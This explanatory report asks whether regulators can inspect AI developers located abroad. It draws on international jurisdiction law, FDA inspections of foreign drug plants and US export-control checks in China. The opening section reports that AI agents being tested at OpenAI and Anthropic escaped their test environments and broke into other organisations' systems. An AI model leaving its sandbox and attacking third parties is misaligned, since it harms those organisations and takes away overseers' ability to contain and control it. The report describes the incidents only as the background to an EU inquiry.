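# Can regulators inspect AI developers located in another country?

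## What inspecting a developer abroad involves, and where a regulator's power stops

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but people in nearly every country use their models. A government that wants to check how a developer works will therefore often find that the company is based abroad. A regulator in Brussels or London may want to know how a company in California or Hangzhou trained a model, what data it used and what its own tests found before release. The people and records that could provide this information are under another government's laws. The inspecting regulator is the public authority that wants to check, and the home government is the government of the country where the company is based. The regulator might check through an on-site inspection, in which officials or their experts enter premises to examine equipment, records and people,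 or through a remote assessment, in which they rely on documents, video or remote access to the company's systems.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is now in this position. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson stressed that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". How much more it could do to companies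 in California depends on a rule of international law that is about a century old.

### Making rules for conduct abroad, and enforcing them there

In international law, prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make binding rules, and it can extend to conduct in other countries. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to act physically or compel people, for example by searching an office or seizing a server. A state cannot exercise enforcement jurisdiction in another country without that country's consent.

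The leading case on the distinction arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer Lotus struck and sank the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt, killing eight Turkish nationals. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and prosecuted him for manslaughter, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it.

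The Court decided for Turkey in 1927, on the casting vote of the Court's president. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Inside its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to events that took place elsewhere. Turkey had respected the limit by arresting Demons in a Turkish port, over an act that killed people on a Turkish ship, rather than sending police to France.

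The ban on acting in another state's territory has held up much better than the wide discretion to regulate conduct there. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, calls the ban uncontroversial and describes enforcement abroad without the host state's consent as "absolutely unlawful". Kamminga reads the law on rule-making more narrowly than the Court did, saying that states in practice accept that a country may regulate conduct abroad only if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that almost everyone now disapproves of it. Treaties from 1952 onwards reversed its result for ship collisions, so that only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may now prosecute. Serdy blames much of the criticism on misreadings and discusses five, none of which concerns the ban on enforcement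 abroad.

Chinese and European lawyers also agree that a state may not enforce its law on foreign territory unless the other state consents. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) states this rule. It was written for a joint working group whose conveners include a Chinese state-linked research institute and Xiamen University. A regulator that wants to visit a developer in Hangzhou should therefore not expect the Chinese government to take a looser view.

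The most promising basis for an AI regulator's jurisdiction abroad is the effects principle, which allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. American courts developed it in competition cases, and European authorities have since relied on it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, as Kamminga recounts. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that nobody has fixed how large the effect must be, and that online almost anything can arguably affect almost anything else. A model that millions of Europeans use meets any plausible threshold, but one that a company only tests in its own laboratory is harder to cover unless it does damage in Europe. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had hit any organisation based in the EU, and the answer helps determine whether the principle applies.

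A written demand for documents falls somewhere between making a rule and raiding an office. Van Benthem and colleagues suggest that an order addressed to a particular company may already count as enforcement. They observe that authorities in criminal investigations often order a company on their own territory to produce data it controls abroad. They consider it too early to say whether this practice has changed the law. The EU's AI Act makes this method easier because it requires foreign providers of the models it covers to appoint a representative in the EU, as William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* explains.

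Remote access raises a similar difficulty. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats reading publicly available data as an act at home, even if the server is abroad. It distinguishes this from accessing a private computer abroad that is not open to the public. On that view, a regulator may question a public chatbot from its own office. Whether it may log in to a developer's internal servers is less certain, even if the developer supplies the password. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime does let its members' authorities retrieve data stored in another member state if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. But states wrote that convention for criminal investigations, so it serves an AI regulator more as a model for new rules than as a source of authority.

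### What there is to inspect

Developers usually guard a model's weights most closely. These are the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. A large model may have a trillion of them, which at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Weights are therefore easy to move, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. They are poor evidence of how the developer made the model, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the full list of training data from them.

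Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the most common design, a rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each weight and each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and finish the job in about 17 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the days they ran can calculate the total number of operations and compare it with what the developer declares about its model and data.

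A regulator might ask for more than weights and compute. The table lists the main items, where a developer usually keeps them, and how much an inspector can do from another country.

| Item | Where it usually sits | What an inspector can do from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Servers of the developer or a cloud company, often with working copies in several countries | Download them if the developer publishes them; otherwise send the model questions and study its answers |
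| Code for training and running the model | The developer's internal code store | Read it on a shared screen or through a restricted login, if the company agrees |
| Training data | Large storage systems, usually close to the training chips | Examine samples, lists of sources and summaries; moving the whole set is slow and may breach privacy or copyright law |
| Training logs (the running record of a training job) | The developer's internal servers | Read copies, without knowing whether other logs exist |
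| Chips and data centres | Fixed sites, often far from head office and sometimes the property of another company | See buildings and cooling equipment in satellite images; see nothing of what the chips compute |
| Internal test results | The developer's files | Read copies, and repeat some of the tests with access to the model |
| Incident records | Internal reports and messages, and the files of any victims | Read copies, and compare them with what the victims recorded |
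| Staff | Mostly head office, with some in foreign branches | Interview volunteers by video |

Sometimes what a regulator wants to inspect is already in its territory. Developers serve European customers partly from data centres in Europe, so a working copy of a Californian model may be running in a building that European officials could lawfully enter. They would find the finished model there but very little about its training. When a developer rents chips in a third country, however, that country's government also has a say. Cloud systems can also split data among servers in several states, and van Benthem and colleagues note that investigators may then be unable to tell which government to ask for consent.

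A regulator can review documents from abroad with little loss, but it has to inspect chips where they are. Interviewing an engineer by video, perhaps with the company's lawyer off camera, is a weaker test than a conversation beside the machines. Inspectors on site can also ask about a room or a server that appears in no document. These advantages are a large part of the case for on-site inspection, which arms-control specialists regard as the gold standard, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper proposes new international institutions, but it leaves trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase of its plan and warns that on-site inspections can be politically contentious.

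### May it ask, can it get an answer, and is the answer proof?

The word "inspect" covers three questions that can have different answers: whether the regulator is allowed to demand something, whether it can get it, and whether what it gets proves anything.

A regulator's right to demand answers depends on its own statute as well as on international law. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the AI Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no authority to demand answers about these events, though the two companies may be willing to give them.

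Even a regulator with an undisputed right to see a developer's training logs has no power to send someone to California to collect them. It can impose a penalty in its own jurisdiction, up to 3% of the company's yearly sales under the AI Act, and hope that the company prefers to cooperate. The company may instead pay the penalty or leave the market. Its home government may also have a blocking law, which bars companies from giving information to foreign authorities without permission.

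Proof is the hardest of the three to obtain from a distance. Even if a developer hands over a full and accurate log of a training run, the regulator still does not know whether the company did another run a month earlier on rented chips. Showing that a declaration leaves nothing out requires evidence from outside it, such as a count of chips, electricity records or a former employee's account. The public learned of the summer's break-ins partly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and replies from those two companies alone cannot rule out others.

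How much proof a regulator needs depends on whom it suspects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent with a state's resources that is willing to spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. That assumption is sensible for a treaty between rival powers but too demanding for a routine check on a company that has customers, auditors and thousands of employees who might talk. The assumption becomes relevant again if the company's home government wants to help it hide something.

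### Four routes to a foreign developer

A regulator cannot enforce its rules abroad on its own, so it needs agreement from someone in the other country. It can seek that agreement in four ways.

One option is to let a company sell its product only if it opens its records or premises to inspection, as medicine regulators do with foreign drug factories. The sanction, a refusal or a fine, takes effect in the regulator's own country, so the condition itself does not break the Lotus rule. A visit still requires the company's invitation and its home government's tolerance. The regulator's leverage depends on how much the company wants to sell in that market. This approach works badly for a model that the developer only uses internally, because the regulator has no approval of that model to withhold and can at most threaten the company's other products.

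A regulator can also ask the home government directly for consent. Consent may cover a single visit or a standing programme, and it need not be formal. Kamminga notes that police often investigate abroad on the basis of informal contacts between forces. With consent, officials can enter premises lawfully, and the home government may use its own powers to make a reluctant company cooperate. In return, it will usually want a say in what the visitors see, and it can withdraw its consent if relations worsen.

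Governments that sign an inspection treaty agree in advance to admit inspectors, sometimes from a permanent international body, under set rules. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, judge from nuclear and chemical agreements that strong inspection powers have been vital to the bodies that run those agreements. No treaty yet gives anyone such powers over AI developers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have yet to examine many questions of implementation in detail. A treaty is also the slowest route, and the United States and China would themselves have to accept inspectors.

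The quickest way to inspect a developer abroad is with its agreement. A developer can open its systems to outside experts within weeks, including unreleased models that no market rule covers. But foreign officials who want to use public powers on its premises, such as taking sworn statements or seizing files, also need the home government's consent, which the company cannot give. Private experts who come as the company's guests don't need that consent because they use no such powers. However, the company decides what its guests may see and when they must leave, and that access may not satisfy a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the EU's AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, according to press reports that Constantin relays. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent its formal requests.

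## Market access as leverage: how medicine regulators inspect factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects hundreds of foreign drug factories every year, although it cannot force its way into any of them. Owners let inspectors in because they want to sell medicines to Americans. The FDA carried out 621 drug inspections abroad and 444 at home in fiscal year 2023, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In September 2023, 58% of the plants registered to make drugs for the American market were overseas.

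### From registration to import alert

A plant enters the inspection system when its owner registers it. In January 2024 the FDA's list of plants subject to inspection had 4,743 entries, 2,763 of them foreign. The list contains mistakes because it depends on what companies declare. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023 the FDA asked more than 500 plants for records to decide whether they needed an inspection. It then removed more than 200 from the list, some because they made nothing for the American market. Plants missing from the list are harder to find. Hagstrom and Mizell (2026), in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*, report that the FDA proposed to close a loophole that lets foreign factories keep raw drug materials hidden from the agency.

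The FDA cannot visit every plant every year, so it uses a risk model to rank foreign and domestic plants together and works down the list as far as staffing allows. In fiscal 2019 the list had about 4,200 plants, and the agency carried out about 1,700 inspections. Most of its inspections are these routine checks, called surveillance inspections. It also inspects plants before approving a new drug, to check that the data in the application are genuine, and "for cause", for example after a complaint or a recall.

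American drug plants usually get no warning of a routine inspection, while foreign plants have often had weeks to prepare. US law does not require notice in either case. On arrival, the investigator presents credentials, watches production, copies records, takes photographs and samples, and questions staff. The investigator judges the plant against written rules called good manufacturing practice, which cover matters such as quality control, equipment and laboratory testing.

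At the end of the visit the investigator hands over a list of any problems, and the company usually replies within 15 working days. The FDA then decides whether the problems are serious enough for official action. In fiscal 2019 it decided that they were in 13% of drug inspections. It may send a warning letter threatening enforcement unless the company corrects the violations promptly. It may also issue an import alert, which allows its border staff to detain the company's products without examining them. The FDA keeps one alert for plants that break its manufacturing rules and another for plants that refuse inspection.

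### Why a foreign plant opens its doors

Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses entry. The FDA doesn't have to find anything wrong with the medicine. The FDA (2026) explains in Import Alert 66-79 that drugs from such a plant should generally remain subject to detention until the agency has completed an inspection. A company seeking removal from the import alert may submit another inspector's report, but the FDA will use it only to decide how soon to visit.

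This rule removes the main advantage of refusing. A manager who thinks the plant has an 80% chance of failing an inspection still does better to let the investigator in, because refusing is certain to keep the plant's drugs out of the American market. Refusing makes sense only if the visit itself would harm the company more than losing that market would, for instance by exposing a valuable secret.

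Companies can obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) lists behaviour that may count as obstruction, such as leaving the investigator in a conference room without documents, sending workers home for the day, or deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over. The FDA accepts reasonable explanations, such as the time needed to translate records. A plant may also black out financial data, prices and some research data, because the FDA has no right to inspect them.

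If an American food company refuses an inspection, the FDA can ask a court for a warrant (FDA, *Refusal of Inspection by a Foreign Food Establishment or Foreign Government*, 2022). An American warrant has no force in Hyderabad or Shanghai, so when a foreign factory refuses, the FDA must instead rely on blocking its products at American ports.

The food rules also cover refusals by the plant's home government. If that government denies an investigator a visa without a reasonable explanation, or orders the investigator to leave before a scheduled visit, the FDA can treat this as a refusal and block the plant's food. If the government keeps refusing inspections for every food establishment in the country, the FDA may block food from all of them. The drug provision mentions only the owner, operator or agent, so a visa denial does not by itself make a medicine adulterated.

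The FDA still asks the home government to cooperate. Before it schedules food inspections, it writes to the foreign government, whose officials may accompany the investigator. Some companies do not comply despite the threat of an import ban. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that had refused its requests for records.

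### How often inspectors come, and with how much warning

The table shows GAO's figures for drug inspections by fiscal year. The last column divides the 2023 inspections by the number of plants counted a few months later.

| Location | Plants, January 2024 | Inspections 2019 | Inspections 2021 | Inspections 2023 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 | 36 |
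| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 | 18 |
| Germany | 195 | 69 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| All foreign | 2,763 | 977 | 59 | 621 | 22 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 | 22 |

At the 2023 rate, a foreign plant would be inspected about every four and a half years on average, roughly as often as an American one. Chinese plants received half as many inspections per plant as Indian ones. Many plants wait longer than average. The Associated Press found that about 42% of 4,700 plants were overdue for inspection (Fortune, 2024). Most of the overdue plants were in the United States, but more than 340 were in India and China. Under the FDA's guidelines, a plant not inspected for five years is a significant risk.

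The FDA's inspections cover foreign food far less thoroughly than foreign medicine. Flynn (2026), in *Today's Topic*, reports that the FDA averaged 917 foreign food inspections a year from 2018 to 2023, against an annual target of 19,200. The power to block imports evidently doesn't ensure that a regulator has enough inspectors.

The FDA has recently made more effort to inspect foreign plants unannounced. In a press release on the change, the agency says it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had advance warning. Conditions at foreign plants may be worse, but the FDA also picks plants by risk, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse. A pilot programme in India and China should give better evidence, because the FDA planned to compare about 250 unannounced visits with about 250 announced ones. In 2024 officials told GAO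 that they expected this to take several years.

Miller and Zeta, two senior FDA officials, report in their August 2026 article *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the unannounced share of inspections in India rose from 47% of 139 in fiscal 2025 to 87% of 76 in fiscal 2026 to date. In China it rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114. These figures cover only inspections by the FDA's offices in the two countries, and investigators who fly in from the United States have usually done most of the foreign drug inspections. The percentages work out at about 65 unannounced visits in India in fiscal 2025 and 66 in the first ten months or so of fiscal 2026, so the share rose mainly because announced visits fell, from about 74 to 10. In China unannounced visits roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

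### Finding inspectors and interpreters

The FDA struggles to keep people willing and able to do this work. Its main pool has about 230 posts for drug investigators. GAO found that between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into the pool and lost 105. A new investigator needs two to three years of experience before inspecting foreign plants alone, and 36% of the pool did not yet have it. Four of the seven investigator posts in its India office and seven of the nine in its China office were vacant.

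Officials named travel as the biggest reason investigators leave. One investigator spent 41 hours in transit to reach a Monday inspection in China, and another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. Some spend as long as 15 weeks a year abroad, according to ProPublica. European inspectors now cover many of the European plants, so a larger share of the Americans' trips are long ones to India and China. Unannounced visits require more staff because the FDA sends two investigators for safety, where it usually sent one before. *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (Malis, Dailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the agency also laid off dozens of people who helped arrange these trips, though it later rehired some.

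Investigators abroad have generally relied on the inspected company to provide translation. An interpreter paid by the company can soften an answer or omit part of it without the investigator knowing. The FDA designed a trial in China to compare company interpreters with ones from the US State Department. In July 2025 the agency said it could not start the trial until it had the resources, according to the web page that tracks the recommendations from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022).

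### The pandemic as a test of remote assessment

In March 2020 the FDA stopped almost all its inspections because of COVID-19. It made three foreign drug inspections between then and 1 October, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. Normal foreign inspections began to resume only in March 2022, so for two years the FDA had to supervise foreign plants mostly from a distance.

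The FDA has overseen drug factories partly by asking for their records. US law obliges drug companies to supply records on request, and in fiscal 2021 the FDA carried out nearly 600 record reviews to gather information that it would normally have collected on site. It also sent requests in response to particular dangers. After tests found toxic methanol in hand sanitisers, it sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to see whether they were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more after contaminated cough syrups and similar medicines were linked to over 300 deaths outside the United States, mostly of young children. Companies that failed to reply, or replied inadequately, received warning letters or went on import alert, through which the FDA kept suspect products out of the country without visiting the plants.

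The requests worked because the FDA already knew what it was looking for. It could ask whether a company tested for methanol and treat a missing answer as a reason to act. Broader reviews went less smoothly. Industry groups told GAO that companies often did not understand what the FDA wanted, and that some sent huge volumes of paper, hoping it included the right document. Investigators sometimes received the wrong records, and they could not easily resolve the confusion by talking to the company, because a live call would have turned a compulsory records review into a voluntary "remote interactive evaluation".

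These evaluations use live video and screen-sharing, and come closest to a visit. The FDA did only nine in three years, all with foreign plants. Staff in the United States worked through the night to match Asian office hours, and thick walls and machinery interrupted the Wi-Fi. More seriously, the company held the camera, so investigators could not tell whether they were seeing the whole plant. The FDA had no power to act if an employee refused to point the camera at a machine, although it can punish a company that stops an investigator on site from photographing one. It used video only when a company was waiting for a decision on a product and so had a reason to cooperate.

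Foreign regulators had similar experiences. GAO questioned seven of them, and the six that had used live video all cut back on it once travel resumed. Two said they could not read the body language of staff, which may show when someone is nervous.

Another reason the FDA cut back on remote assessments is that one meant to replace an inspection takes about as long as the inspection itself, apart from the travel, and largely occupies the same investigators. Officials would rather have those investigators on site. All ten current and former investigators whom GAO interviewed preferred inspecting in person except in limited circumstances, such as a drug application from a plant with a good record.

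During the pandemic, nobody assessed the same plants both remotely and in person and compared the results. The share of FDA inspections that led to official action rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, but the number of such findings did not rise. The FDA was then visiting mainly the plants it already had reason to suspect, so the higher share is not good evidence that plants got worse while there were fewer visits. The evidence on what remote tools miss therefore consists mostly of the judgement of people who have used them. They broadly agree, though investigators who visit factories for a living may be inclined to value visits.

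Remote tools still play a role, though a smaller one. The FDA uses records to decide which plants to visit, to follow up specific suspicions and to support decisions on new drugs. In December 2024 it extended its import alert to plants that ignore a compulsory request for records. It has also tried joint inspections, in which one country's regulator visits the plant while others follow by video, and had taken part in two by May 2024.

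### Relying on each other's inspectors

A regulator can avoid some foreign visits by accepting inspections done by the regulator in the factory's own country, an arrangement called mutual recognition. The United States and the EU agreed on this for medicines in 1998 but never fully put it into practice. They revised the agreement in 2017, after each side had spent years studying how the other's regulators worked.

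The EU assessed the FDA as a single body and accepted it in mid-2017. The FDA assessed each EU country separately, because national authorities have some discretion in applying EU law. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes the process. American officials first watched the EU audit a national authority against 78 indicators, which included observing that authority's inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then reviewed the country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, sample inspection reports and training records. An authority needed the legal powers, money and trained inspectors to do the job, but it did not have to follow the FDA's procedures. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits, and in July 2019 the FDA accepted the last country, Slovakia.

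The United States and the EU trust each other's factory inspections only in part. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* states that recognition applies to routine surveillance inspections. For Malta it leaves out sterile medicines, and for Slovakia it covers only certain ingredients for drugs taken by mouth. The agreement excludes human blood and tissues, and advanced therapies such as those based on genes or cells. The EU medicines agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* adds that the two sides have postponed a decision on human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines, and will discuss products still in clinical trials later. Each side may still inspect in the other's territory whenever it wants, and neither has to copy the other's enforcement decisions.

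Sharing inspection reports required separate confidentiality arrangements because the reports contain trade secrets. The FDA may share those secrets without the company's consent only if the receiving government has promised in writing to protect them and the FDA has certified that the government can do so.

Under the agreement, the FDA used European reports in place of almost 200 of its own inspections in fiscal 2023, up from about 100 in 2019, according to GAO. The agreement helps much less in India and China. The FDA has not sought agreements with either country, citing their capacity to oversee their own plants and the maturity of their regulatory systems. It can use reports from European visits there, but did so fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. Some plants in those countries also have separate production lines for Europe and America, so a European inspector may never see the American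 line. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) explains that European authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries since October 2025, after judging each case. Mutual recognition works best where the two regulators were already similar. AI testing bodies that want a similar arrangement would first have to go through the same slow study of each other's work.

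### What would carry over to AI developers

For an AI regulator, the most useful part of the FDA's system is the rule that refusing an inspection counts as a violation. A regulator in another country may be unable to prove that a model is dangerous if the developer withholds the evidence, but it can easily prove that the developer withheld it. A legislature could write the same rule for AI. The regulator would then need something it could withhold from developers that refuse, and models differ from medicines in this respect.

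Customs officers can hold a shipment of medicine at a port, but they can't detain a model that a developer in California or Hangzhou serves to users over the internet. A regulator can still act within its own territory by ordering the developer's local subsidiary to stop sales, telling app stores to remove the product, and forbidding local businesses to buy it. The EU's AI Act provides for fines and for withdrawing a model from the market. Some users will get round a block by routing their traffic through another country, but a company that sells to banks and hospitals would still lose most of its business in the country that blocked it.

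Models that anyone can download are much harder to block. Once the weights are public, copies sit on thousands of computers, and banning the developer does not remove them. A developer that gives its model away may also earn little or nothing in the regulator's country, in which case it has no commercial reason to accept an inspection that might expose its methods.

A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. In 2023 American hospitals ran short of cisplatin, a common cancer drug, after an Indian plant that supplied about half the market stopped production following an FDA inspection. The FDA has also let banned factories keep shipping particular medicines when it feared a shortage. Banning an AI model would cause similar problems if hospitals, software companies and government offices had built their work around it. The developer might therefore doubt that the regulator would carry out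 its threat. Fines and bans on new versions only are more believable threats, because existing users can keep using the model they have.

The food rule on government refusals would be harder still to copy. The FDA's threat to block a country's food is believable because the United States can usually buy the same food elsewhere. If the US government denied visas to European inspectors, a European threat to block every American AI model would be hard to believe while American companies supply many of the best ones.

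Even a willing developer would be harder to inspect than a drug plant. An FDA investigator can watch the next batch being made by much the same process as the last, but a training run may have ended months before an inspector arrives, with the chips since reassigned to other work. The AI inspector would therefore depend more on records, which FDA investigators found the least satisfactory kind of evidence on its own. There is also no agreed equivalent of good manufacturing practice for training a safe model, so two competent inspectors could see the same thing and disagree about whether it was a violation.

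AI regulators would have fewer inspections to do. The FDA has to cover 2,763 foreign plants, while only a few dozen companies at most train the most capable models. A team of twenty or thirty could visit each company every year, if governments could recruit people with the right skills at public salaries. Smaller countries might not need their own team. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom already base most of their decisions about foreign drug plants on other regulators' inspections. A country with too few customers to put pressure on a developer could do the same, if a larger regulator had inspected that developer and was willing to share its findings.

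## Checks by permission of the other government: export controls and company audits

The FDA mostly has to persuade factory owners to let its inspectors in. In China, American officials who want to check how a company uses sensitive technology, or how its accountants audited its books, have also had to persuade the government. Beijing obstructed both kinds of check for years, then relented after the United States threatened Chinese companies with a specific loss if the obstruction continued.

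### How an end-use check works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. It carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer declared. Most checks take place after delivery, but BIS does a few before it grants an export licence, to find out whether the buyer is a genuine business.

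Specialists at BIS choose the targets by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky buyers. They ask the exporter for papers such as the licence, the invoice and a description or picture of the goods. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, then arranges the visit with the foreign government or the company. At the site the officer asks to see the goods or, if they are no longer there, documents showing what became of them.

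Afterwards the officer recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company had no office at its stated address. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

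A company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot verify may go on the public Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that company, and they must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. The Entity List is much harsher, because exporters need a licence for any goods specified in the company's entry, and BIS may have a policy of refusing those licences. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that a committee of several government departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

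BIS does not always follow up a failed check. Only eight of the 94 unverified cases in the Russia audit led to a place on the Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before the export, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. There are just 11 of these officers, according to a bill introduced in July 2025 and reproduced on congress.wiki, which works out at nearly 150 checks each. The bill would create a programme of at least 20 officers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With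 Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS also asked Congress for money to hire 18 in fiscal 2026. Trade-promotion staff do some of the remaining checks, and GAO warned that BIS has no guidance to ensure that they are qualified and impartial.

### How China came to allow more checks

For years Chinese officials frustrated American attempts to check on computers and other technology sold for civilian use. Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, warned in 2003 that licences for some Chinese companies would become harder to get without more cooperation. In April 2004 BIS and China's commerce ministry signed an End-Use Visit Understanding setting out procedures for the visits. According to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Juster told reporters that by October American teams were visiting sites on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions.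 He also said that a country that gave access could expect more flexible licensing in return.

The understanding left the Chinese government in control of each visit. According to a report by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, the understanding allows only one full-time American officer in China and requires Chinese consent for every check. The chairman concluded that BIS could not carry out meaningful checks on those terms, and urged the Commerce Department to renegotiate them or restrict exports further. He was a fierce critic of BIS, but the agency itself has acknowledged "lengthy scheduling delays" in China. Such delays may give a company that has diverted its goods time to bring them back or prepare an explanation.

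In October 2022 BIS added a deadline to its requests for checks. If a government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* points out that a company can go from no restrictions to the harshest list in little more than four months because its government failed to arrange a visit. Unlike the FDA's drug rule, the new policy penalized companies for their government's refusal, which gave them a strong reason to press their officials for a visit.

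The first results came within ten weeks, in December 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 25 Chinese companies and institutions off its restricted lists after successful checks, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). It removed another 27 in August 2023. The table shows how many checks BIS selected each fiscal year on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. The fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2023 was the first under the new policy.

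| Fiscal year | Checks selected | Export shipments for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions early in 2023, which would have made visits easier under any policy. But BIS had cleared the first 25 companies before then, so the deadline probably also had an effect.

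The same threat failed in Russia. BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022 because it still could not complete checks on them. The United States had been refusing licences for sensitive exports to Russia since February, so those companies and their government had little left to lose by blocking a visit. Chinese companies, by contrast, could still buy many American goods and wanted to keep doing so.

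Visits increased, but BIS did not supervise them well, so China's consent was not the only obstacle. The figures in the table come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which found that 99 of the 642 checks had stayed open in BIS's computer system for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS's managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other cases the result was unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on the internal watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but replied that checks are only one part of its enforcement.

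Even in 2023, BIS selected only about one shipment in 8,000 for a check. Specialists pick risky shipments, so a suspicious buyer of AI chips should be much more likely to be checked. It is hard to tell how much more likely, because the Russia audit found that specialists used different methods and kept no records of how they had chosen their targets. One looked back 12 months for suspicious transactions, and another looked back five years.

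### AI chips that move, and chips that stay put

The BIS annual report does not show how many of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 concerned AI chips. It does describe a large alleged failure of the controls. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the American company Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

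Visiting a buyer before a sale should reveal some problems. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the two buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses. Yet visits before a sale made up only 3% of BIS's checks in fiscal 2025.

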